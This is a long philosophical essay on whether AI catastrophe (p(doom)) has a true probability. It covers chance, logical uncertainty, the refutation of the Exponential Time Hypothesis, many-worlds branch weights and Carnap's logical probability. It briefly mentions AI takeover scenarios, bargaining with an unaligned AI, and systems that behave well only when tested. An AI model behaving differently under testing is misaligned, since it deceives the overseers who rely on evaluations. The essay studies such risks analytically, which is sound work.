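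Each number determines the next, but the same sequence of letters can continue in more than one way. The starting points that produce any given sequence of t letters form an interval of length 1/2ᵗ, so it is natural to treat the letters as tosses of a fair coin. List and Pivato conclude that determinism rules out chances between 0 and 1 only at the level where it holds. They consider it a category mistake to mix the levels by asking for the chance of a letter given the exact number.

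They also test whether a probability is purely a matter of ignorance by asking whether it would become 0 or 1 given the full history at the relevant level. Police might be one-third confident that Jones committed a murder, but the full history would settle whether Jones did it. A forecast of next month's thefts at a railway station would stay uncertain even if the police knew everything about the city's social history so far.

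Lyon accepts that probabilities in deterministic theories are objective but denies that they are chances. He regards them as a third kind, which he calls counterfactual probability because it helps explain what would have happened if conditions had been different.

### Human history as a roulette wheel

Some facts about an AI catastrophe resemble a spin of the wheel. If one begins, it will begin in an odd or an even second, and any smooth distribution over the starting time makes these about equally likely. Whether one begins at all is a different matter. If every plausible way of building superintelligence ends badly, or none does, the chance is close to 1 or 0 under almost any weighting of the possibilities. If the outcome depends on a few large matters, such as whether two governments sign a treaty, history is like a wheel with two or three very wide bands, and the chance depends almost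 entirely on the initial density. A stable 10% would require catastrophe to depend on many small accidents, with about a tenth of the possibilities in every neighbourhood leading to it, and there is no good evidence that history works like this.

Strevens' version also requires frequencies of starting conditions, which we don't have because 2026 happens only once. Myrvold's version requires reasonable people's estimates to converge. Published estimates vary widely, which suggests they may not. But forecasters disagree about how AI development works as well as about its present state, and their estimates might converge if they agreed about how it works.

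List and Pivato's condition is much easier to meet, because a coarse history of laboratories, laws and elections up to December 2026 almost certainly has more than one possible continuation. This allows a chance between 0 and 1 but doesn't determine its value. List and Pivato acknowledge that even their system of letters allows many sets of chances. They favour equal chances because exchanging A and B leaves the pattern unchanged, but extinction and survival have no such symmetry. Part of the uncertainty may also not meet their condition, since how hard alignment is for a given method could be a settled fact.

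### The case for a true p(doom), and its date

A true p(doom), if one exists, changes over time. Lewis illustrated this with someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at first, 26% at 11:30 after some bad luck, 78% at 11:45, and 100% from 11:49, when she arrives. Suppose there is now a 50% chance of an effective treaty on AI next year, and that the chance of extinction by 2036 will be 4% with the treaty and 16% without it. The chance of extinction is 10% today, but next year it will be 4% or 16%. A statement of the true p(doom) must therefore specify both the deadline for the catastrophe and the date on which the chance holds. If List and Pivato are right, it must also specify a level of description, because the chance given the public history of AI companies could differ from the chance given every detail of their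 models.

The best reason to believe that AI catastrophe has a true probability is that people talk about risk as something they can discover. It makes sense to say that the danger rose last year without anyone noticing, or that a law reduced it although everybody thought the law was useless. Those claims are hard to understand if the only probabilities are people's opinions. Loewer's rule would supply the true probability. Nobody can calculate it, but that is no objection, since there was a true distance to the Sun before anyone could measure it.

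But astronomers knew what would count as measuring that distance. For extinction, the number depends on a choice of measure and a level of description, and there may be no fact about which choice of either is right. Extinction may then have no objective chance, which philosophers call a chance gap, or its chance may be an interval, such as 2% to 30%. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) objects that it is unclear how such an interval should affect anyone's expectations. On present evidence, the case against a precise true p(doom) is stronger, because the accounts that give a stable number rely on features that roulette wheels have and human history probably lacks.

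Forecasters can still use the idea of chance. Myrvold reads the Principal Principle as a rule about people's beliefs about chances, which applies even if the world contains no chances between 0 and 1. On this reading, the person who averaged 1% and 25% to get 10.6% has a consistent credence, even if there was no true chance for her to find.

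## Uncertainty about facts that are already settled

Before a lorry drives onto an old bridge, the steel is already either strong enough to carry it or too weak. The driver doesn't know which, or whether a gust of wind will hit the lorry halfway across. Engineers call uncertainty about the wind aleatory and uncertainty about the steel epistemic. In a deterministic world the wind would be settled too, but an inspector could still test only the steel in advance.

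A forecast of AI catastrophe usually combines uncertainty about future events with uncertainty about facts that are already settled. For example, it is still open whether governments will sign a treaty on AI in 2029, but there may already be an answer to whether a given training method would produce a superhuman system with the aims its developers intended. If there is, part of Hubinger's 10% reflects ignorance of a settled fact.

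### How hard alignment is

Training a model is a computation, so once the program, data and starting random numbers are fixed, arithmetic determines the resulting model, just as it determines the digits of pi. People can usually discover the result only by running the computation, but it is already settled before they do.

Opinions about how hard alignment is vary widely. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, techniques that already existed in 2023, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than humans. An Anthropic researcher said at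 the time that the staff's views averaged out to a nearly even spread across the possibilities, because there was almost no evidence either way.

Other writers were more confident. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can shape an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can shape a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.

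One objection is that difficulty isn't a single fact, because a problem that is hopeless with one method could be simple with another. Nobody knows which methods developers will try or how much time they will have. It is therefore better to state the claim for a particular method and kind of system, as Yudkowsky and Soares roughly do. Each method then has its own settled fact, though the choice of method remains open. Even for one method, that fact might be the share of runs that go wrong rather than a yes or no, since the same procedure could produce a safe system from some starting numbers and a dangerous one from others.

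### Ten attempts

Suppose that ten companies each build a superintelligence, and that someone gives each attempt a 10% risk of failing disastrously. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Now suppose that all ten companies use the same method, which either always works or always fails, and that the 10% is someone's credence that it fails. The probability of at least one failure is then only 10%, because either all ten attempts fail or none do. As in the previous case, the first attempt has a 10% chance of failing, and the expected number of failures is one.

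The two cases also differ in what people can learn. If the risks are independent, the tenth attempt still has a 10% risk after nine successes. If all ten attempts depend on one method, one success shows that the other nine are safe, and a decisive test before the first attempt could eliminate the danger.

Most real estimates probably fall between these extremes. One can write such an estimate as a mixture:

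P(catastrophe) = P(hard) × P(catastrophe | hard) + P(easy) × P(catastrophe | easy).

Someone might think there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard for the methods in use, with a 45% risk per attempt if it is hard and a 1.25% risk if it is easy. These numbers are invented. The overall risk per attempt is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.0125, which is again 10%. If the ten attempts are independent once the difficulty is fixed, the three cases compare as follows.

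| | First attempt | At least one failure in ten | Tenth attempt after nine successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| One shared fact | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Mixture of hard and easy | 10% | 29% | 1.3% |

A person who says only "10%" could hold any of these three views. In the mixture, the 10% is a weighted average of two possible chances, 45% and 1.25%.

### What changes each part

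Some evidence bears on whether alignment is hard. Suppose a model always passes an audit of its internal workings if alignment is easy, but passes only 30% of the time if alignment is hard. By Bayes' theorem, a pass lowers the credence that alignment is hard from 20% to 0.06 / 0.86, or about 7%, and the risk of one attempt falls from 10% to 4.3%.

A treaty that made developers stop at the first sign of trouble would change a different term, the risk if alignment is hard. It might cut that risk from 45% to 15%, which would bring the total down to 4% while leaving the credence in "hard" at 20%. The two forecasters would then report nearly the same number. But if a new experiment convinced both that alignment is hard, the one who relied on the audit would go to 45% and the one who relied on the treaty to 15%. Evidence about terrorists or careless governments could change the remaining term,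 the risk if alignment is easy.

Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If today's models would behave equally well in both kinds of scenario, their good behaviour is no evidence about which kind is real, however many models people test.

### Probabilities for mathematical truths

If arithmetic already determines how a training method will turn out, the rules of probability make it difficult to represent uncertainty about the result. When philosophers apply these rules to sentences, every logical truth has probability 1, and so does everything that follows from sentences with probability 1. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on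 a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, the person would have to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Philosophers and computer scientists call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty, and it can remain even when a person has all the relevant data. *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* describes a network with one largest clique, a group of points that are all linked to one another. The network is fully known, so whether point 17 belongs to the clique is already settled, but finding out may take more computation than anyone can carry out. *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017), written when the conjecture was still open, suggests treating a probability in such cases as a kind of approximation, the best answer a reasoner can get with limited computing power.

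Ian Hacking proposed a modest fix in his 1967 paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. On this view, people must give probability 1 to what they know, but they can know P, and know that P implies Q, without yet having inferred Q. Someone can therefore give a 10% probability to a remote digit of pi being 7 without breaking any rule. The weakness of this fix is that it also allows them to give 90%.

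The statistician I. J. Good called a probability "dynamic" if thinking alone can change it. Chess was one of his main examples. The rules and the position on the board settle whether White can force a win, but a player's probability of winning changes as she looks further ahead. Good used this idea to ask when more thinking is worth the time. If another minute of analysis is unlikely to change her move, she should play.

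### A market in unproved sentences

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, sets a much stronger standard than Hacking's. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a credence of 30%. Each day a slow process of deduction adds newly proved sentences to a list, and the reasoner sets new prices. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at those prices, and each one's running time on day n is limited to some fixed power of n.

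Call an assignment of true and false to all the sentences a "world", and say that a world is still possible on day n if the proofs found so far don't exclude it. For a trader T, let V be the set of all values that T's holdings have on any day n in any world still possible on that day. T exploits the market if

V has a lower bound but no upper bound.

A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader of the permitted kind exploits them.

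Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion. Their algorithm simulates a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget. Each day it chooses prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, whichever world is real. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices always exist, because the rules require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices.

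They also proved several results about any prices that meet the criterion. The price of each sentence approaches a limit, and these limits obey the ordinary axioms of probability. If a program can quickly write out an endless series of theorems, the market eventually prices each one near $1 by the day the program reaches it, even if its proof is far too long to find by then. For a series of remote digits of pi in which no permitted trader can find a pattern, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. An ideal but limited reasoner can therefore give a probability of 10% to claims that are already true or false.

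These guarantees apply only in the long run. If someone replaced the prices on the first million days with nonsense, the market would still meet the criterion. The theory shows that uncertainty about settled facts can have a sensible structure, but it doesn't determine whether 10% is the right credence today for a single claim about alignment. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

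In a recent case from computer science, many experts were confident about an already settled fact and turned out to be wrong. The case involves a problem called 3-SAT, which starts with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses.

Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, explained an easy improvement in an interview with Peterman (*MIT Complexity Theorist*). A clause with three variables excludes one of their eight settings, so a program can try the other seven and repeat this on the remaining n − 3 variables. That takes roughly 7^(n/3), or 1.91ⁿ, steps.

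The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, implied that such improvements eventually run out. It said that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this is false. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm takes about

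2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O allows for a constant factor. The exponent divided by n tends to zero, so for large enough n it falls below cn for any positive c. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof for the proof-checking program Lean, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

Under the standard axioms, the only permissible credence in ETH was always 0, because ordinary mathematics implies that it is false. A cautious person who gave it 50% in 1999 violated the axioms, just as someone who gave it 99% did. We therefore can't use the axioms to decide who reasoned well, and have to look at the evidence people had.

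Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had set out his reasons for believing the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) about two years earlier and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, and he thought this worth noting, although it was not mathematical evidence. He wished for a theorem like the one that supports P ≠ NP, which shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of others. He knew of none for ETH but believed it anyway.

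How much the failed searches supported ETH depends on the probability, f, that they would have failed even if ETH was false. If we start from even odds and assume that the searches were bound to fail if ETH was true, Bayes' theorem gives a credence in ETH of 1/(1 + f). That is 91% if f is 10%, and 56% if f is 80%.

There are now reasons to think that f was high. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. No practical experiment with this algorithm could have revealed its advantage. Researchers also posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later, so people had missed a fairly accessible idea for 27 years. Simplifying a proof is much easier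 than looking for one without knowing that it exists, but the episode still suggests that experts should treat their own failures as weaker evidence than many of them did.

Williams had already drawn a similar conclusion from the history of the field. He told Peterman that surprisingly fast algorithms turn up all the time, whereas proofs that a problem is hard usually confirm what everyone expected. He disbelieved a stronger version of ETH and put the probability that P ≠ NP at only 80%. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow called the remaining 20% "nearly 20% too high". He thought people who argued from past surprises were ignoring the many theorems that went as expected, and that no surprise on that scale had occurred since the early 1990s. The refutation of ETH supports Williams' general caution, but it doesn't show that his 80% was right, because P versus NP is still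 open.

Some people who relied on ETH did not have high credence in it. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions such as the stronger version, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. According to Williams, Impagliazzo stressed that its proposers had deliberately called it a hypothesis, not a conjecture. Refusing to hold any opinion would also have had drawbacks. Barak argued in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012) that discarding all evidence short of proof does not make science go faster.

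A credence of 90% in ETH was therefore not clearly a mistake, since about one in ten claims held with that confidence should turn out false. Complete certainty was a mistake, because no evidence can move a probability of 1. Gasarch listed four of his favourite assumptions. AI systems had recently refuted three of them, and the fourth had turned out to be true. If each had an independent 10% chance of being false, the probability of three or more failures would be about 0.4%. But the three that failed rested on much the same evidence, namely that clever people had looked for better algorithms and not found them. Treating them as independent risks is the same error as treating ten uses of one alignment method as ten separate gambles.

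Claims that people derived from ETH can still be true after its refutation. Suppose someone was 90% confident of ETH, knew it implied claim B, and thought B had a 60% chance of being true if ETH was false. Her probability for B was 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96%, and after the refutation it should be 60%. Likewise, someone who accepts an argument that AI catastrophe is likely, and then finds a false premise in it, should fall back to the probability she gives catastrophe without that premise, which could be well above zero.

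The evidence about alignment resembles the old evidence for ETH in that nobody has found a method known to work on a superintelligence. How strongly this supports the pessimistic scenario depends on how likely researchers were to have found such a method by now if one exists. They have been looking for much less time than people have spent on 3-SAT.

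## Branch weights in many-worlds physics and talk of "fractions of worlds"

People who discuss AI risk often talk about the fraction of "worlds" in which humanity survives. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, they could mean this literally. All the futures that branch from 2026 would be real, and humanity would go extinct by 2036 in some of them but not in others.

### From one random result to many branches

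Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller particles, can describe a particle as being in two conditions at once, such as spinning up and spinning down. Physicists call this a superposition. Anyone who measures the spin sees only one result. On the textbook account, the measurement makes the superposition collapse at random into one condition. Each condition has a number called an amplitude, and the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, gives the probability of each result as the square of its amplitude.

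In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that collapse never happens. The measuring device goes into a superposition of showing "up" and showing "down", and the person who reads it then goes into a superposition of seeing each result. Light, air and everything else nearby soon carry traces of one result or the other. This process, called decoherence, leaves the two parts of the superposition with practically no effect on each other. Each part is then a separate branch, or world, in which someone has seen one definite result. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*, the philosopher David Wallace compared the split to a partial mirror dividing a beam of light, which also requires no special law of splitting.

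Suppose the amplitudes are √0.9 for "up" and √0.1 for "down", so the branches have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On the textbook account, these weights are the chances of the two results. But both results are certain to happen on Everett's account, so it is unclear why anyone should be nine times as confident of seeing "up" as "down".

### Why counting branches fails

Treating the two branches as equally probable, because there is one of each, conflicts with experiment. If someone runs the device 1,000 times, there is a branch for every possible sequence of results, and in the great majority of sequences close to half the results are "up". Physicists see about 900 "up" results. As *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) explains, only a tiny minority of branches would match the Born rule. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues that Everett's theory requires equal weights, and that the evidence therefore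 refutes it.

Wallace replies that counting branches isn't a consistent rule. Suppose a quantum coin lands heads on one branch and tails on another. Counting gives heads a probability of 1/2. If someone on the heads branch tosses again, there are three branches, and the first toss landed heads on two of them. Counting now gives the first toss a 2/3 probability of heads, although it is already over. There may also be no definite number of branches to count, since a Geiger counter in a distant laboratory splits the world constantly. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) defends another way of counting, but the ratios it produces agree with the Born rule.

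### Two arguments for using the weights

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational person who accepts Everett's theory should bet as if branch weights were probabilities. Wallace defended the argument in *Everettian Rationality* and later developed it into a formal proof.

A simplified version starts with a spin measurement that produces two branches, "up" and "down", each with weight 1/2. One bet pays £100 on the "up" branch and nothing on the "down" branch, and another does the reverse. If someone pays out the winnings and erases every record of the spin, both bets leave the same situation, with £100 on one branch of weight 1/2 and nothing on the other. A rational person should therefore value the bets equally, which means treating "up" and "down" as equally probable.

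Now suppose that "up" has a weight of 2/3 and "down" has 1/3. Another measurement can split the "up" branch into two branches of weight 1/3 each. All three branches now have equal weight, so the person should treat them alike. Two of them are "up", so she should bet as if "up" had a probability of 2/3. The same method works for any fraction.

The argument assumes that she doesn't care about the extra split, or about anything on the branches except the payments. The philosopher David Albert imagined someone who cares more about branches on which she is fatter, because there is more of her there. Wallace's axioms exclude this attitude, but *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that he has shown only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, not that we should accept them. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*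 (2018) discusses another objection, that the proof is circular. Decoherence separates the branches only approximately, and ignoring the remaining interference because its weight is tiny seems to assume already that tiny weights are improbable.

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Sebens and Carroll start from belief instead of betting. After a measurement, an experimenter who hasn't looked at the result could know the state of the whole universe and still not know which branch she is on. They assume that her credences about one device should not depend on what happens to the rest of the universe.

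Suppose two devices record the same spin, and the branches have equal weights. On the "up" branch the devices show hearts and clubs, and on the "down" branch they show diamonds and spades. If the second device were wired the other way round, "up" would give hearts and spades, and "down" would give diamonds and clubs. The rewiring doesn't affect the first device, so the observer's credence in hearts, and therefore in "up", should be the same under both wirings. The second device, considered alone, still shows clubs and spades with equal weight, so her credence in spades should also be the same. But spades goes with "down" in the original wiring and with "up" in the new one, so her credences in "up" and "down" must be equal. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the rewiring would change the weight of spades from 0.1 to 0.9, and her credence in spades would no longer have to stay the same.

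Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, thinks that problems with this kind of uncertainty probably make the attempt fail. Until news of the result reaches the experimenter, nothing about her differs between the branches, so one could describe her as a single person on both. The uncertainty also arises only after the measurement, which is too late for a forecast. Sebens and Carroll accept that someone who knew the full quantum state would not be uncertain about anything before the measurement, although they still derive rules for deciding in advance.

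If either argument succeeds, a person who knows the branch weight of extinction should use it as a probability when making decisions, but neither argument helps anyone find out what the weight is.

### What people mean by "10% of worlds"

Some people do mean quantum branches when they talk about fractions of worlds. *Making Sense of P(doom)* (2025) defines an objective p(doom) as the measure of quantum timelines in which doom occurs. It treats this measure as real but practically impossible to know, and distinguishes it from a person's credence.

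More often, "worlds" are possibilities, each weighted by how likely the speaker thinks it is. In an April 2022 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky said he expected humanity to fail at alignment and proposed that it try to "die with dignity". He described how people behave in the "surviving worlds", and at one point specified "possible worlds with any significant shred of subjective probability". This usage makes sense even if there is only one universe.

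Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes his definition of dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the log odds in bits are

log₂(p / (1 − p)).

A project adds about one bit whether it raises p from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky used this scale to give people credit for improving humanity's prospects even if those prospects remain very poor, not to estimate how many branches survive.

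People who talk about "fractions of worlds" can also mean imagined reruns of history. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, one participant imagined going back 1,000 years and rerunning the world from the same quantum state, and expected a noticeably different result. In a deterministic world with a single future, an exact rerun would always end the same way, so the person imagining it has to decide what to vary and how much.

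These three meanings can give different numbers. Suppose someone has a credence of 50% that alignment is hard for the methods in use. If it is hard, 90% of the branch weight ends in catastrophe by 2036, and if it is easy, 10% does. Her credence in catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

But the branch weight of catastrophe is either 90% or 10%, and she can be certain that it isn't 50%, because whether a given training method works is a settled fact that is the same on every branch. If alignment is hard, the 10% of the weight without catastrophe belongs to branches on which people choose another method, stop in time or escape in some other way.

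Someone else might know how hard alignment is and think that catastrophe depends on a quantum coin toss. She would also report 50%, but in her case half of the branch weight would end in catastrophe. Reruns of history from 2026 with slightly different accidents would give roughly the same figures as the branches. Reruns from 1950 might give quite different figures, because people could have developed other kinds of AI.

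### How far quantum luck could change AI development

The branch weight of catastrophe is far from both 0 and 1 only if microscopic events can change the outcome. Wallace described three ways in which such events have large effects. People amplify them deliberately in experiments. Some natural processes also amplify them, such as when a cosmic ray causes a mutation that leads to cancer. Most importantly, tiny differences grow in chaotic systems such as the weather. As a rough illustration, a disturbance that doubled in size every two days would grow from the width of an atom to 1,000 kilometres in about three and a half months.

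Wallace doubts that reasoned decisions depend on luck in this way. He thinks there is probably no branch on which he decided to shoot someone that morning, because random events in his brain weren't what kept him from doing so. Similarly, quantum luck probably won't make a careful laboratory director reckless, though it could make her seriously ill and leave someone else in charge.

A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion expected noise in brain cells to cause visible differences between timelines within weeks. He added that random events in the formation of eggs and sperm change which people are born. That could transform history over a century, but it can hardly affect AI by 2036, since nearly everyone who will make the important decisions is already alive. Another contributor doubted that small accidents would often prevent extinction, and compared this to expecting them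 to prevent the industrial revolution. By 2036 the branches will almost certainly differ in their weather and accidents, and perhaps in some close elections, but these differences affect the total weight of the branches where humanity goes extinct only if they can change whether extinction happens.

Nate Soares and others argued about this in the comments on Matolcsi's (2024) post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi had suggested that humans on surviving branches could, in effect, compensate AIs for sparing humans on the others. How much they could offer depends on the weight of the surviving branches. Soares supposed that someone is 50/50 on whether the facts of computer science make alignment achievable for humanity. If they don't, he asked, how far back would one have to go before changing just 75 quantum bits could save us? Each bit halves the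 weight, so 75 bits leave about one part in 4 × 10²². He chose this number because survivors with less weight could not offer enough to secure even one star for the others.

Soares guessed that saving a doomed Earth, starting from the present, would take more than 75 bits, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail. He thought 75 would very likely be enough starting 50 years earlier, because different people would be born. Matolcsi thought the world was more chaotic than that, and gave the example of a nuclear attack on Taiwan that halts chip development.

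Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, offered Soares' own career as a counterexample. If Soares' existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion, and his birth depended on a little quantum luck, then that luck changes the probability of survival by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. But the one in ten billion is an average over the situations Soares might be facing. His work could matter a good deal if alignment is moderately difficult and almost not at all if Earth is doomed, and his guess of 2⁻⁷⁵ was only about the doomed case. Greenblatt acknowledged that this made his argument messy.

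If Soares is right, the branch weight of catastrophe is extremely close to 1 under the pessimistic hypothesis, even when a person's credence in catastrophe is only 50%. Matolcsi's view implies a less extreme weight. Nobody has a method for measuring branch weight, so there is little reason to read Hubinger's 10% as an estimate of it.

### Whether surviving branches are a comfort

If many-worlds is true, humanity almost certainly survives on some branch, however small its weight. Some people also argue that because nobody can experience being dead, each person should expect to find herself on a branch where she survives. This idea is called quantum immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark takes it seriously, while Wallace, Carroll and the philosopher David Papineau see no compelling reason to treat survival differently from other outcomes.

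The disagreement affects what a survivor should believe. Suppose the person with 50% credence that alignment is hard is still alive in 2036, and that any catastrophe would have killed her. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that it was hard should fall to 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. If she had been certain of surviving in either case, her survival would not be evidence, and her credence should stay at 50%. Even then, quantum chance can't change settled facts. The forum post *quantum immortality* gives the example of a guess at the tenth digit of pi, which is right on every branch or on none.

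Others have asked whether we should spread our risks across branches. Suppose that one of two choices, investing in AI or not investing, leads to catastrophe on 98% of the branch weight and the other leads to none, but nobody knows which is which. If people decide by a coin that has already landed, they make the same choice on every branch, so the weight of catastrophe is either 98% or 0. If they decide by a quantum coin, they make each choice on half of the weight, so the weight of catastrophe is certain to be 49%. The credence in catastrophe is 49% in both cases, but the quantum coin guarantees that a large share of the future survives and a large share doesn't.

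Wallace thinks many-worlds should mostly not change our decisions, because multiplying each outcome's value by its branch weight gives the same result as multiplying it by a probability of the same size. He considers someone who drives home drunk without hurting anyone. The driver killed somebody on other branches, but a person who had thought clearly about the risk should already have been very worried. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, also doubts that the theory calls for extreme caution.

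Many-worlds does give expected value a more concrete meaning for one-off events. If extinction has a branch weight of 10%, the expected toll of 800 million out of eight billion people is an average over real branches. But this works only when the probability is a branch weight. In the example above, someone who is 50/50 on whether alignment is hard would calculate an expected toll of four billion if the catastrophe is extinction. The average over branches would be 7.2 billion if alignment is hard and 800 million if it isn't.

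People can also care about more than the average. In a conversation with Carroll that *Inequality Penalty* quotes, the philosopher Lara Buchak imagined a hundred possible future versions of him. Each could receive $1 million, or 98 could receive $1 million, one $20 million and one nothing. The unequal option has the higher average, at $1.18 million, but Buchak thinks he may reasonably give extra weight to the version who gets nothing. Someone who feels the same about extinction would take less comfort in the surviving branches than their weight suggests. They could be equally cautious if there were only one world, since Buchak's point applies whether or not all the possible futures are real.

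## Probability as support from the evidence

When jurors judge how probable it is that a defendant is guilty, they are trying to work out how strongly the evidence points to guilt. A juror who forgets the fingerprint evidence may feel very confident and still get this wrong. On the evidential view of probability, a forecaster such as Hubinger can make the same mistake about AI catastrophe.

### Keynes and Ramsey

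The economist John Maynard Keynes developed this view in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, regards the book as the seminal text of the logical interpretation of probability. Keynes held that a probability is a logical relation between some evidence and a conclusion. He thought that premises can partially support a conclusion without proving it, and that the degree of support is as objective as proof. For example, when people say that Darwin gave good grounds for accepting natural selection, they don't just mean that they feel inclined to agree with him.

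Keynes thought that a claim is probable only relative to some evidence, just as a place is three miles away only relative to some other place. If extinction is 10% probable relative to the evidence available in 2026, that remains true even if new evidence in 2027 raises the figure to 40%.

Keynes could not define the relation in simpler terms, and he believed that people must perceive it directly, at least in simple cases. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey replied that he perceived no such relation and suspected that nobody else did. He thought nobody was sure what probability one claim gives another, even when the claims are as simple as "this is red" and "that is blue".

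A defender of Keynes could answer that a long proof is either valid or not, even though people often fail to see which. But mathematicians agree about the short steps in a long proof, whereas people disagree about probability relations even in the simplest cases. Ramsey also considered tracing a person's present beliefs back to those they held before any evidence. He called it "a meaningless question" which of these initial beliefs are justified. He expected that natural selection had produced them and that they had a general tendency to favour simpler possibilities.

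### Carnap's measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate degrees of support instead of perceiving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates his method with three individuals and one property, which here can be three AI systems, a, b and c, each either safe or unsafe. There are eight complete descriptions of this small world. A measure m gives each description a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The support that evidence e gives to hypothesis h is then

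c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e).

The result depends on the weights. One option is to weight all eight descriptions equally. Another, which Carnap used, is to give each possible number of safe systems equal weight and then split that weight evenly among the descriptions with that number.

| Safe systems | Descriptions | Weight of each (equal) | Weight of each (Carnap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
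| Two | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| One | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| None | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Before any evidence, both measures give c a probability of 1/2 of being safe. Suppose someone then learns that a is safe. With equal weights, the probability that c is safe stays at 1/2, and learning that b is safe too wouldn't change it. With Carnap's weights, m(a safe) is 1/2 and m(a and c safe) is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, so the probability for c rises to 2/3. If b is also found to be safe, it rises to 3/4. Laplace's rule of succession gives the same values as Carnap's weights.

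Carnap preferred his weights partly because they allow people to learn from experience. Keynes had considered the same choice for two playing cards from different packs, one of which turns out to be black. Weighting the arrangements equally gives the other card a 1/2 probability of being black, while weighting the numbers of black cards equally gives 2/3. Keynes decided that only the first method was legitimate. Two leading defenders of logical probability therefore disagreed about one of the simplest cases, which supports Ramsey's objection.

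Carnap later accepted a whole family of measures. If u of the first s systems are unsafe, the probability that the next one is unsafe is

(u + λ/2) / (s + λ),

where λ is a positive number that determines how slowly evidence changes the result. Suppose that ten systems have all been safe. The probability that the next one is unsafe is 1% if λ is 0.2, 8% if λ is 2, and almost 50% if λ is 1,000. Carnap's axioms do not determine λ, so two people can agree on the data and the formula and still give 1% and 50%.

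The results also depend on which terms the language contains. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that science often advances by introducing new terms, which changes Carnap's degrees of support. For example, a researcher might start to distinguish systems that are safe from systems that behave well only when tested. She would then have more possible descriptions to weight, and might get a different answer from the same ten systems.

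### Evidence as what a person knows

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson agrees with Keynes that support is objective but denies that logic alone determines it. He assumes an initial probability distribution P, which measures roughly how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. The evidential probability of a hypothesis h is P(h | e), where e is a person's total evidence. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson identifies total evidence with everything the person knows.

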